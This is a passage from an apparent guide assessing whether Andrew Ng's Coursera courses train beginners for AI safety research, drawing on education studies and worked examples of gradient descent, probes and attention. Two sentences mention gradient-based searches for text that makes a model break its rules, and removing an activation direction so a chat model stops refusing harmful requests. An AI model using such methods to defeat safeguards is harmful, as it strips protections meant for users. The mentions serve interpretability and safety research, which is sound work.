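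Fixing so much in advance makes the work easier to grade automatically. *LDL 3: Deep Learning Pedagogy is Hard*, by a learner who had also written course exercises, describes wanting practice in setting up a new dataset and experimenting freely, then considers what an autograded version would require. To grade the results, the teacher would need every student to use the same data, data preparation and network design. Setting only a target score would be no easier, since students could reach it by training a bigger network for longer. The post concludes, "I guess I can understand why the thing I want doesn't already exist."

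The Deep Learning Specialization does give some practice in making decisions. Its third course, on managing machine learning projects, has longer quizzes instead of programming assignments. Ng's team calls these quizzes "machine learning flight simulators". The *LDL 3* author found questions like these dull, and would rather try different fixes on the faulty model.

### The same task with less help

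A teacher could set the house-price task with much less support and still mark it automatically. By default, nbgrader replaces the teacher's solution with the comment "YOUR CODE HERE" and a line that causes an error until the student writes something, according to nbgrader's *Customizing how the student version of an assignment looks*. The student might get one sentence on what the function should return, some tests, and no formulas or hints. They would have to look up or derive the slopes and decide how to organise the calculation. If a test also required a line with a cost below 10, they would have to find a suitable step size and number of steps. They would still have a question, clean data and a way to know when they had finished. The GPT-2 notebook that Nanda and Smith recommend is closer to this format than to Ng's assignments.

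With an empty file, the learner starts with a question like "does size predict price around here?" They have to find sales records, notice that some list the area in square metres, decide which sales to hold back, and pick a baseline. They also have to check their own code, for example by changing w slightly and seeing how the cost changes. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 lowers the cost by 6.5, from 85,000 to 84,993.5, which gives a slope of −650 and matches the formula. The Deep Learning Specialization has an exercise on this technique, called gradient checking, in its second course, but with an empty file the learner has to think of using it.

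Several of these steps are unrelated to gradient descent, and a complete beginner could spend a weekend on them while learning very little about machine learning.

### What the format does well

The notebook's main advantage is fast feedback. A wrong function usually fails within seconds, just below the line that caused it. The expected answers are occasionally wrong, though. *Some Notes on Coursera's Andrew Ng Deep Learning Speciality*, a learner's account from 2018, describes more than an hour spent trying to fix correct code because two assignments listed the wrong output.

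Learners also have nothing to install, and the learner who wrote those notes did one assignment on an iPad. According to the forum's *FAQ*, learners who download the labs and run them at home often get errors from missing software or files, and the course staff don't support home set-ups. Anyone who goes on to research will eventually have to deal with these problems, but they're a bad place to start.

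The subscription also covers the computers. In 2018 they had no graphics processors, which speed up training, so a network in the earlier courses could take 15 minutes to train. In the later courses, learners worked with networks others had already trained. Access to the labs ends with the subscription, so learners who want to keep their work have to download it first.

Most importantly, beginners can finish the course. Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for Supervised Machine Learning* shows an average of 4.9 stars from more than 30,000 ratings, though people who gave up are probably less likely to leave one. One reviewer had just left high school and found all the mathematics accessible. The course doesn't suit everyone. One reviewer who knew calculus and linear algebra but had never used Python couldn't complete the final assignment. Another thought that someone who knew both Python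 and calculus could finish all three weeks in a day.

In *Advice on coding*, a Deep Learning Specialization student called DariusG understood all the lectures but felt that the assignments taught nothing, "since the bases are already given". The student also asked why the course made people write algorithms by hand when libraries exist. A mentor replied that writing the central part of an algorithm builds the intuition people need when their first attempt at a problem fails, and that the template lets them concentrate on that part. This is a good reason to write algorithms by hand but a weaker defence of the template, because when a first attempt fails in these notebooks, the learner usually has a test or an expected answer to help find out why.

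## Does guided, automatically checked practice teach people to work alone?

Whether all this help holds learners back depends on what they need to do afterwards. The easiest task is another exercise of the same kind, such as writing the slope function again for a model with two inputs. A new kind of exercise is harder, because learners know the idea but nobody has shown them the steps. The hardest task is setting their own problem, as research requires. A course could be very good at teaching people to solve exercises without teaching them to set problems.

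There don't seem to be any controlled experiments on Ng's courses, so the evidence comes from school pupils, undergraduates and people taking other online courses. Education researchers have argued for decades about how much help beginners should get, but the two main camps disagree less about courses like these than the titles of their papers suggest.

### The case for heavy help

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argued that teachers should show beginners exactly what to do and how to do it. Their argument starts from the limits of working memory, where conscious thinking happens. Working memory holds four to seven new items, loses most of them within 30 seconds without rehearsal, and may be able to process only two or three at once. These limits don't apply to things a person already knows well.

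A beginner who starts from an empty file and wants to fit a line to house prices has to keep track of the Python syntax, the layout of the data, the formula for the slope and the order of the steps, all of them new, while searching for a solution. Kirschner and colleagues think this search uses up the mental capacity that learning needs, so that someone can work on a problem for hours, and even solve it, while learning almost nothing.

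Kirschner and colleagues' main experimental support is the worked-example effect, in which students learn more by studying problems with full solutions than by solving equivalent problems themselves. Sweller and Cooper found this with algebra students in the 1980s, and other researchers have since repeated the result with many kinds of learner and material. Kirschner and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment by Klahr and Nigam in which science pupils learned far more from direct instruction than from discovery. The few who learned by discovery showed no sign of having learned the material better than those taught directly.

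The article is a review by committed advocates, who chose the studies and didn't combine them into an average effect. But it makes an important distinction between learning a discipline and practising it. Experts can investigate open questions because they already have the knowledge to do so, but novices don't necessarily acquire that knowledge by imitating them. This is a serious objection to telling a complete beginner to learn safety research by doing some. A computing educator who discussed the argument in Communications of the ACM found it hard to accept, since it seemed obvious "that the way to learn to program is by programming", but still thought the evidence was strong enough to question how people teach the subject.

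Ng's courses closely follow the guided approach, moving from a video to finished code to a lab with a few gaps. A mostly filled-in notebook is therefore a reasonable design for someone new to Python. But the optional labs only work as worked examples if the learner studies them.

### When help stops helping

Defenders of the worked-example effect found that it shrinks as learners gain experience, then reverses, so that solving problems becomes better than studying solutions. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues reviewed the research in *The expertise reversal effect* (2003) and concluded that techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners can stop working, or even do harm, with more experienced ones. The explanation again involves working memory. A person who already knows a step still has to read the explanation and match it to what they know, which is extra work with no benefit. For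 example, someone who can write gradient descent from memory still has to read the template's formulas, comments and variable names to find the line left blank.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean narrow knowledge of a particular task, not professional mastery. A learner could therefore gain this kind of expertise in gradient descent within weeks while remaining a novice at nearly everything else in machine learning. That suggests removing help one skill at a time. Learners may not need a template for the slope function by the third attempt, but they may need worked examples for much longer when choosing a baseline or deciding whether a difference is only chance.

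Most of the help in Ng's graded notebooks is with code. The staff make the research decisions beforehand, and learners rarely see how. One remedy from advocates of guided instruction is the process worksheet, which describes the phases of a task and offers rules of thumb for each. In a 2005 experiment that Kirschner and colleagues describe, law students who had such a worksheet prepared more coherent and accurate cases than students who had to work out the procedure themselves. A one-page worksheet for experiments, with prompts about the baseline, the held-out data and the most likely bug, would be easy to write.

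Learners are also bad at judging how much help they need. Kirschner and colleagues report that Clark, in a 1982 review, found that weaker students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less. Stronger students who chose a highly structured version also liked it, but learned less than they would have with more freedom. Clark suspected that these stronger students expected the structured version to teach them the material with the least effort. If this applies to adults studying online, people who find guided courses comfortable may be the ones who should stop taking them.

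### Struggling before the explanation

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has spent years testing the opposite order, called productive failure. Students first attempt a problem that needs an idea they haven't learned. They usually fail, and the teacher then gives a full lesson that builds on their attempts.

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe one of Kapur's experiments, with 133 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a public school in Singapore. The same teacher gave all the pupils four 50-minute lessons on the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. One group began by spending 40 minutes inventing a formula to show which of three footballers had scored most consistently over 20 seasons. They produced six solutions on average, and none of them arrived at the standard deviation. The teacher then compared their solutions and taught the standard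 one. The other group started with explanations and worked examples, and worked on the footballer problem afterwards.

On a test the next day, both groups did about equally well at calculating a standard deviation. The pupils who had struggled first were better at explaining why the formula has the form it does, and at adapting it to a type of problem they hadn't been taught. Among them, those who had come up with more solutions tended to score higher. Kapur assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, to the two methods, so the classes may have differed in other ways, but other evidence supports the result.

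*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before instruction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on understanding and on applying ideas to new problems than students who had instruction first. The average student in the problem-first group did better than about 64% of the instruction-first group, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 standard deviations in studies that followed Kapur's design principles most closely. Kapur invented the method and helped judge how well other studies had followed it, so an analysis by someone less invested would be useful.

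A gentler version may also work for adults. In *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), ETH Zurich reports that students on one of its courses could attempt problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60% did so, and their pass rate was 20 percent higher than the course's usual 55%. But these students volunteered, and would probably have done better anyway.

The method gives no advantage for routine procedures. Sinha told Tech & Learning that "instruction first will work as well" for computing something like a standard deviation. The method also helped younger children less than older students. Kapur and Roll say it has been less effective for general skills not tied to a subject, and they recommend using it for only three to five key ideas in a semester.

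The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Kirschner and colleagues object mainly to leaving novices to discover things for themselves, and Kapur's students always get the full lesson, so neither side recommends giving a beginner an empty file and no instruction. They disagree about whether the lesson should come before or after the first attempt.

Ng's courses nearly always explain first. This probably doesn't hurt learners on what the autograder checks, since most of that is procedures, but it may leave them with less understanding of why the procedures look as they do. For example, if a slide shows the cost function before learners have tried to write one, they don't have to wonder why it squares the errors.

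### Doing, watching and feeling that one has learned

The closest evidence on this sort of online course comes from an introductory psychology course that Georgia Tech ran on Coursera in 2013, which Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues studied in *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (2015). Besides the usual videos and weekly quizzes, learners could sign up for interactive exercises from Carnegie Mellon University, many with hints and with feedback designed for particular mistakes. Of the 27,720 people who registered, 1,154 took the final exam.

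Among learners who used the exercises, doing one standard deviation more of them went with quiz scores 0.44 standard deviations higher. The same increase in watching videos or reading pages went with scores only about 0.065 higher. Quiz scores predicted exam scores with a coefficient of 0.65. Multiplying the two links gives about 0.29 standard deviations on the exam for extra exercises and 0.04 for extra videos. The difference was not simply due to time spent, since learners averaged 21.6 hours on the exercises and 25 hours reading.

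Watching had some value. Among people who did a lot of both watching and exercises, 31% scored in the top quarter on the exam, compared with 15% of those who mostly watched and 16% of those who mostly did exercises. But 38% of those who mostly watched scored in the bottom quarter, compared with 13% of those who mostly did exercises.

These are correlations. Koedinger and colleagues adjusted for scores on an initial test and used software that looks for causal patterns in such data, but keen students may do more exercises and also learn more for other reasons. The quiz questions came from the same bank as Carnegie Mellon's materials, so doing the exercises was partly practice for the quizzes. The exam is a better measure because the Georgia Tech instructor wrote it separately. With those cautions, the result favours the guided, automatically checked practice that the advisers worry about,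 at least over watching the videos, which many people choose instead.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment at Harvard that supports the same conclusion and gives a reason for caution about course reviews. The experiment split 149 students in introductory physics courses into two groups for two lessons. Each student had one lesson as a polished lecture and the other as an active class, with identical slides and handouts. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked round to help, and then saw the same solution.

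After each lesson, students took a 12-question test written by a member of the team who hadn't seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated how much they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, and the smoothness of a good lecture as a sign that they were learning well.

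Not all students have this mistaken feeling. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt that they learned more in active sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey study with results closer to Harvard's, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

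Ng is an exceptionally clear lecturer, and the 4.9-star average on his first machine learning course mostly reflects how people felt about it, so it is poor evidence that the course teaches well. Complaints are poor evidence for the same reason. DariusG, the student who felt that the Deep Learning Specialization's assignments taught nothing, may have been right, but that feeling doesn't show how much the assignments taught.

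### Leaning on the autograder

Students can also come to rely on an autograder instead of checking their own work. *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Pairs of students wrote programs of about a thousand lines, which the grader ran against 42 tests. Many students changed something, submitted it and used the score to decide what to do next. In one term, 46% of pairs submitted a version that scored lower than an earlier one.

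The next term, the teachers introduced a penalty. If a pair's score dropped between submissions, they permanently lost half of the drop from their final grade, although the teachers forgave the largest drop. The table compares the two terms.

| | Without penalty (163 pairs) | With penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 8.96 | 4.62 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
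| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Average grade | 92% | 82% |

About a third of the students who answered a survey said they had tested their own code more. One admitted that in earlier courses "I would just make changes and test using the autograder". But about a fifth mentioned stress, and a dozen pairs stopped trying to improve once they reached 90 or 95%, because they didn't want to risk a penalty.

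It's hard to know how much of this was better learning. The teachers also dropped a 12-hour wait between grades, stopped giving marks for students' own tests, and supplied some basic tests. In the first term they couldn't tell requests for a grade from ordinary saves of shared work, so they counted both, which probably exaggerates the fall in submissions. The typical pair did as well as before, but the weaker pairs did worse. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the old grades were inflated and the new ones more accurate, but they call this conjecture. They had no separate test of what the students knew.

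Ng's courses are more permissive than either version because they allow unlimited resubmissions without penalty. The gaps are also only a few lines long, which makes guessing more practical than in a thousand-line program. A learner who tries a plus sign, then a minus sign, then another axis until the error disappears gets the same mark as one who worked out the answer.

### The outcome that nobody has measured

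Most of this research measures performance on exercises that someone else has set. The table compares what the main studies measured with the abilities a researcher needs.

| Source | Same kind of exercise | New exercise | Setting one's own problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapur and Roll, Singapore experiment | Calculating a standard deviation | Explaining the formula; a type of problem not taught | Not measured |
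| Sinha and Kapur | Procedures | Understanding and transfer | Not measured |
| Koedinger and colleagues | Weekly quizzes | Partly, through the instructor's exam | Not measured |
| Deslauriers and colleagues | Test on the day's topic | Partly, since the test's writer hadn't seen the lesson | Not measured |
| Baniassad and colleagues | Project grade | Not measured | Not measured, though students reported testing their own code more |

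The closest thing to evidence on independent work comes from medical schools. Around 60 in North America adopted problem-based learning, in which groups of students diagnose patients' symptoms from early on and the supervisor is not supposed to solve the problem for them. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a 1993 review by Albanese and Mitchell found that these students got better ratings for clinical performance but scored lower in basic science and ordered more unnecessary tests. Another review that year found no difference in problem-solving ability. Kirschner and colleagues count this against the method, and point out that the better ratings may come from extra time in clinics.

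Would-be researchers could read the medical evidence more generously. The method gives students time in clinics, and someone who wants to do research might accept weaker exam results in exchange for better performance on the job. But even with this method, teachers chose the cases, and the unnecessary tests are a worrying sign because running experiments without knowing why is a common way to waste months in machine learning.

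The gap isn't surprising, because marking an open-ended project takes an expert's time and independence may take months to show. A fair experiment would randomly assign beginners to constant or gradually decreasing help, give them all the same vague question some months later, and have researchers grade the results without knowing who had which training. Until somebody runs it, the claims that Ng's exercises leave people unable to work alone and that they prepare people for research are both plausible but untested.

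### Do the courses take the help away?

The evidence supports giving learners a lot of help at the start and counts against keeping it indefinitely. Teachers call the gradual removal of help fading. Ng's courses fade their help within a single week, from the optional labs to the graded one, but much less over a whole series. For example, the transformer assignment in the fifth course of the Deep Learning Specialization has the same basic form as the early assignments.

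There is a fair defence of giving learners about the same amount of help throughout. Almost every assignment introduces something new, such as a network for images or the attention operation, so a learner near the end is still a novice at that week's topic. The material also gets harder, so the same amount of help covers less of the difficulty.

But by the fifth course, the learner is no longer a novice at loading and splitting data, running the training and comparing the result with a simple baseline, yet the staff mostly still supply these parts. A course designed around the expertise reversal effect would hand these familiar tasks over to the learner one by one, while giving plenty of help with the new idea. Ng's courses leave it to learners to decide to take over these tasks, and the score doesn't show whether they have.

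### Repairs a learner can make

Learners can do much of this fading themselves within the course. No study has tested the following exercises on Ng's notebooks, but each is based on research.

The best-supported change is for learners to attempt a few of the central ideas before watching the video. The cost function is a good candidate. Using the same two houses, 1,000 square feet for $300,000 and 2,000 square feet for $500,000, learners could invent a score for how badly each of two imperfect lines fits. Line A predicts $350,000 and $450,000, so it is $50,000 too high for the first house and $50,000 too low for the second. Line B is exactly right for the first house and $100,000 too high for the second.

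Adding the errors gives line A a perfect score of 0, although it is wrong about both houses. Adding them without their signs gives both lines 100. Squaring the errors before adding them gives line A 5,000 and line B 10,000, so one large mistake counts as worse than two small ones. Someone who has spent 20 minutes on this problem will know what the squared error is for when Ng introduces it, and will see that it is one choice among several.

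Predicting each result before running the cell gives learners practice in judging an answer without a test. Kapur and Roll withhold outside feedback during the first attempt so that students have to evaluate their own solutions. Ng suggests making predictions in the optional labs, and doing so works just as well in the graded ones. Writing the prediction down helps, because learners can easily believe afterwards that they expected the right answer.

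The results become harder to predict when the learner changes the data. Suppose the learner records house sizes in hundreds of square feet, so that x is 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2. The houses and the code are the same, and a line can still fit both houses perfectly. But with a step size of 0.01, which was safe though slow before, the cost now jumps from 85,000 to about 193,000 in a single step and keeps growing, which most beginners would not expect. This happens because the largest safe step size has fallen from about 0.58 to about 0.008. A learner who works out why will understand the advice to put inputs on a similar scale much better than one who has only heard it.

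Breaking code that works is good practice for finding errors. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025), which combined 177 results from 42 papers on learning from other people's mistakes, found that faulty examples taught more when learners received an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves. A learner could swap a plus for a minus in a finished notebook, or leave out the division by m, and write two sentences on how the cost curve changes and why. Study partners can also plant errors in each other's notebooks, which is harder and more like real debugging.

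Learners can avoid relying on the autograder by writing one test of their own before running the supplied ones, and by treating their first submission as the one that counts. For the slope function, calling it on three houses instead of two is a useful test because it exposes code that only works on the example data.

A few days after passing an assignment, the learner should open an empty file and write the main function again without looking at the original. Passing immediately after a lesson is weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Delayed tests can also give different results from immediate ones. Sibley and Fabian found that students whose lessons used technology to adapt the teaching did better than other students on later tests but not on immediate ones. If the learner gets stuck on the rewrite, that shows which parts they had relied on the template for. On a second or third assignment,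 the learner can also write the parts that the staff supplied, starting with loading the data and choosing the step size.

The last repair is to port a finished exercise from TensorFlow to PyTorch. The learner rewrites the code for a familiar idea and gets some practice with the library that most safety researchers use. Porting also raises small problems that come without hints. For the two houses, with w and b both at 0, the course's formulas give slopes of −650 and −400, while PyTorch's standard squared-error function gives −1,300 and −800. Both are correct, but the learner has to work out that the course divides its cost function by two and PyTorch doesn't.

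## How much of what the courses teach does safety research use?

Porting an exercise to PyTorch is worth it only if the exercise teaches something a safety researcher needs, and the two specializations vary a lot on this. They have 37 graded programming notebooks in total, 11 in the beginner series and 26 in the longer one. *Deep Learning Specialization Change Log* (2021) lists 26 graded notebooks, which matches the smaller of DeepLearning.AI's two totals for graded items in that series. The larger total is 43, and the other 17 items are presumably quizzes.

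The table sorts the 37 notebooks by how often someone who experiments on language models would need their content. The sorting is a judgement, and a reader could reasonably move several notebooks one column either way.

| Course | Used constantly | Useful background | Seldom needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning, course 1 | Linear regression, logistic regression (2) | | |
| Machine Learning, course 2 | Neural networks, evaluating a model (3) | | Decision trees (1) |
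| Machine Learning, course 3 | | Reinforcement learning (1) | Clustering, anomaly detection, recommender systems (4) |
| Deep Learning, course 1 | Python basics, networks coded by hand (5) | | |
| Deep Learning, course 2 | | Initialisation, regularisation, gradient checking, optimisers, TensorFlow (5) | |
| Deep Learning, course 3 | Error analysis and choosing priorities (quizzes only) | | |
| Deep Learning, course 4 | | Convolutional and residual networks, transfer learning (4) | Car detection, image segmentation, style transfer, face recognition (4) |
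| Deep Learning, course 5 | Attention, transformer (2) | Recurrent networks, word vectors (4) | Jazz improvisation, spoken trigger words (2) |
| Total notebooks | 12 | 14 | 11 |

About a third of the graded code therefore gives practice in things a researcher uses all the time, and most of that third comes early in each series.

### The basics inside a safety experiment

Interpretability researchers often want to know whether a model's internal numbers contain some piece of information, such as whether the statement it has just read is true. One common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The probe is usually logistic regression, which Coursera lists for the third week of the first beginner course. Gradient descent finds a weight for each number. The probe then computes the weighted sum, z, and turns it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1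 + e^(−z)), so a z of 2 gives a probability of about 88% that the statement is true.

The smallest version of GPT-2 represents each token at each layer with 768 numbers. If a researcher trains a probe on 200 statements, the probe has far more weights than examples. It can therefore almost always separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin, so a score of 100% on those statements is not evidence that the probe works. Researchers detect this overfitting by testing the probe on statements they kept out of training, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels would score about 50%.

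The same week of the beginner course covers overfitting and regularisation, which makes overfitting less likely by discouraging large weights. So someone three weeks into Ng's easier series has met most of the ideas in a real interpretability method. They haven't learned to extract the 768 numbers from a model, or to notice an unfair split between training and test data. If "Paris is in France" is in the training set and "Paris is a French city" is in the test set, a probe can pass the test by memorising facts about Paris.

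Safety researchers also constantly use backpropagation, the procedure for computing slopes in a network with several layers. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the error is −2. The slope for w₂ is the error times the value that reached that layer, −2 × 6 = −12. The error passes back through w₂ before it reaches w₁, so the slope for w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, −2 × 0.5 × 2 = −2.

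PyTorch and TensorFlow do backpropagation automatically, and few researchers write it out. But safety researchers use the slopes it computes for more than training. They can trace the slopes back to the words of a prompt to estimate which word most affected the answer, or use them to search for text that makes a model break its rules. These methods are confusing to anyone who thinks of backpropagation only as part of a training command. That is a good reason to code it by hand once, as learners do in the first course of the Deep Learning Specialization.

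### Background that is better than it looks

The *Deep Learning Specialization* lists 36 hours for its course on images, more than a quarter of the series. That course teaches convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture to detect edges, textures and shapes. Most safety researchers now study language models and will rarely build a convolutional network.

Some of the course is still useful for safety research. One notebook covers residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Transformers have the same connections, and interpretability researchers spend much of their time tracking what each layer adds. Another notebook covers transfer learning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data. With language models this is usually called fine-tuning, and the team in the chatbot example did it when they retrained their model.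 Car detection and neural style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, are much less useful.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. They take up much of the fifth course, although transformers have replaced them in nearly all large language models. Ng's slides for the transformer week, which a Stanford deep learning class was still using in autumn 2025, begin with the weaknesses of recurrent networks. Each successive design was more complex, and all of them worked sequentially. Learners need to understand these weaknesses, but they can do so without building three kinds of recurrent network. The most useful of the course's recurrent network notebooks is probably Dinosaur Island, where a small network invents dinosaur names by repeatedly predicting the next character, much as large language models generate text by repeatedly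 predicting the next token.

The notebook on word vectors also looks dated, and its method is still current. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Learners subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a direction, g, that roughly stands for gender, and then remove that direction from other words:

new e = e − (e·g / g·g) × g

Here e·g means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If e = (2, 3) and g = (0, 2), then e·g is 6 and g·g is 4, so the new vector is (2, 3) − (6/4) × (0, 2) = (2, 0), which has nothing left along g. Interpretability researchers have used the same subtraction on the internal numbers of chat models and found that removing one direction can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. A learner who has done this exercise could follow that result with little extra mathematics.

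The second deep learning course covers initialisation (choosing the starting weights), regularisation and optimisers such as Adam. Researchers usually start with published settings, so they need this knowledge mainly when a run goes wrong.

Reinforcement learning appears only in the beginner series. The third course, *Unsupervised Learning, Recommenders, Reinforcement Learning*, has 18 videos on it and ends with a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program uses deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Deep Q-learning suits a lander with a few thrusters, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so its developers mostly use methods that adjust the probabilities of its outputs directly. The course is still a good introduction to rewards, and to how the reward a designer writes down can differ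 from the behaviour they want.

### What a language model researcher can skip

Decision trees, clustering, anomaly detection and recommender systems account for five of the beginner series' 11 graded notebooks and roughly 42 of its 151 videos. *Machine Learning Specialization* presents these topics as a reason for people who have finished the deep learning series to take the beginner one too, which is a fair reason for a data analyst. Decision trees work very well on tables of customers or house sales, but a safety researcher who studies language models could work for years without training one.

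All of this material has some use. The course also touches on dimensionality reduction, which reduces long lists of numbers to a few, and interpretability researchers use it to plot a model's internals. Some researchers use a form of anomaly detection, looking for unusual internal activity as a warning sign. But these methods are easy to learn when a project needs them, so it's hard to justify spending three weeks on them beforehand.

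### One week on transformers

The transformer is the design that matters most to this field, and the deep learning specialization spends one week on it. *Sequence Models*, Coursera's page for the fifth course, lists five videos, one graded programming assignment and three ungraded labs for that week. The other three weeks have 32 videos and seven programming assignments. Transformers account for five of the specialization's 194 videos and one of its 26 graded notebooks. If the four weeks of the course are about equally long, the transformer takes roughly nine of the specialization's 127 hours. A notebook on attention in the previous week adds a little to that.

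The mathematics isn't long, but it is dense. The model multiplies each token's vector by three sets of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key and divides by the square root of d, the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

attention = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) × V

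Suppose the model is updating "it" in a sentence that also contains "dog" and "street". Keys have length 4, and the dot products of its query with the keys for "dog", "street" and "it" are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by 2, the square root of 4, gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the update for "it" would be about 7.1, nearly all of it from "dog". Each token's key determines how much of its value goes into the update.

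Many learners didn't get this far. In the forum thread *Pedagogy of C5 W4 A1 Transformer*, which dates from around the 2021 revision, a learner who had been "sailing through" until that week listed questions the videos had left open, including where the query, key and value matrices come from and why the model multiplies by the value. The thread's first post, from a former high school maths teacher with a Harvard doctorate in education, praised the rest of the specialization and said the last assignment needed far more scaffolding. It collected 99 likes. One learner found a line of code on the forum after hours of searching, and still didn't know why it had to pass the same input, x, to the attention layer three times. (In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens.)

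Several people in the thread finished the assignment by following TensorFlow's free tutorial, which they said was very similar. A mentor reported that the complaints had led to an hour-long meeting with staff, and the ungraded labs came later. Another learner, using a version from that August, still found a big jump in difficulty.

The earlier notebooks may have given learners too much help. Here the help dropped suddenly, without enough explanation for learners to manage alone, so they copied from elsewhere. Reducing the help gradually would have been more useful. Learners were least likely to understand their own code on the topic they would need most in safety research.

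The course also teaches the original 2017 transformer, which was designed for translation. An encoder processes the whole French sentence, and a decoder generates the English one using the encoder's output. GPT-2 and most of today's chat models have only the decoder, with a mask that prevents each token from drawing on later ones. Someone who passes the assignment has seen all the parts of a GPT-style model but still has to work out which parts of the original design to leave out.

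### What TensorFlow costs a learner

DeepLearning.AI still lists TensorFlow for both specializations. In a 2025 forum thread, *TensorFlow vs. PyTorch*, someone asked whether the image and sequence assignments would move to PyTorch. The person who replied doubted it, since the notebooks had last changed in 2021. In another thread, *Update course 2 and 3 in MLS code examples using Pytorch*, someone made a similar request about the beginner series and was told "don't hold your breath". The person who answered argued that rewriting courses of this size would be a lot of work for an uncertain gain, and that choosing a library is like choosing a programming language, because the concepts stay the same.

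The reply is mostly right about the concepts, and the courses rely on TensorFlow less than their descriptions suggest. Learners on the Deep Learning Specialization write the first nine graded notebooks in ordinary Python with NumPy, a library for arithmetic on lists and tables of numbers, and don't use TensorFlow until the last week of the second course. The first beginner course uses NumPy and scikit-learn, a library of standard machine learning methods. Most of the material that safety research uses constantly therefore needs no conversion, and the main exception is the transformer assignment.

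The person who made the request was taking the beginner series and a PyTorch course at the same time, and described having to "mentally convert" between the two. Converting is hard for a beginner because the two libraries divide the work differently. A learner can train a network in TensorFlow with one command, but in PyTorch usually writes a loop that makes predictions, computes the loss, clears the old gradients, computes new ones, and updates the weights.

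Without the third of those steps, PyTorch adds each new slope to the old ones and gives no error message. In the example from the start, with x = 2, y = 10, w = 3 and a step size of 0.1, three correct updates move w to 3.8, then 4.28, then 4.57, approaching the right answer of 5. Without the clearing step, w goes to 3.8, then 5.08, then 6.33, well past 5. A learner who had only used TensorFlow's single command would have no reason to know that the clearing step should exist.

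Other differences are just as quiet:

- PyTorch's usual cost function for classification expects raw scores, while TensorFlow's expects probabilities unless the user changes a setting.
- In TensorFlow's attention layer, "true" in a mask means that a token may look at a position. In PyTorch's ready-made layer it means that the token may not.
- TensorFlow's attention layer takes its inputs in the order query, value, key. PyTorch's order is query, key, value.

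Someone who ports the transformer assignment without knowing about the masks will get a model that runs but attends to exactly the wrong places. Someone who already understands the ideas can probably learn all this in a few weeks of part-time work. It's a nuisance, but rarely a reason to avoid the courses. Starting the image and sequence courses now just to work on language models is harder to justify, since much of that time would go into a library the learner will soon abandon.

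In late 2025, DeepLearning.AI released a PyTorch alternative, the *PyTorch for Deep Learning Professional Certificate*. Its three courses, listed at 24, 33 and 31 hours, are taught by Laurence Moroney, who used to lead AI work at Google. Fewer than 10,000 people had enrolled, compared with about a million in the Deep Learning Specialization. The courses progress from the training loop to fine-tuning language models and building a transformer from components such as multi-head attention. According to DeepLearning.AI's page, *PyTorch for Deep Learning*, they also cover techniques for interpreting models.

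Those techniques are saliency maps and class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. They have little in common with the methods for recovering the computation inside a language model. Much of the last course is about preparing models for deployment, for example by storing their weights with less precision to shrink them. Safety researchers seldom need to prepare models for deployment.

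The certificate teaches the right library, PyTorch, but it doesn't replace Ng's teaching. DeepLearning.AI recommends knowing the concepts in the Deep Learning Specialization first, and the learner who was taking both kinds of course found the PyTorch one practical but "robotic" without the reasons behind it. Completing both programs would take about 215 hours, but the first PyTorch course takes 24 hours and is enough to learn the training loop.

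### The course closest to research judgement

*Structuring Machine Learning Projects*, the third deep learning course, may be the best use of seven hours in either series for someone who wants to do safety research. It has no code, and it's easy to skip because it produces nothing to show anyone. Coursera lists it as seven hours long, with 24 videos and two graded quizzes, and DeepLearning.AI says people can take it without the other courses.

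Ng's main subject is how to decide what to try next when a model isn't good enough. One of his methods compares error rates on different sets of data. For example, a researcher might train a classifier to flag chatbot replies that agree with a false statement. If careful people mislabel 4% of the transcripts, the researcher would compare that rate with the classifier's error rates on the training data, on new examples of the same kind, and on transcripts from real users.

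| Training data | New examples of the same kind | Real transcripts | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 15% | 16% | The model is too simple, or needs more training |
| 5% | 14% | 15% | Overfitting |
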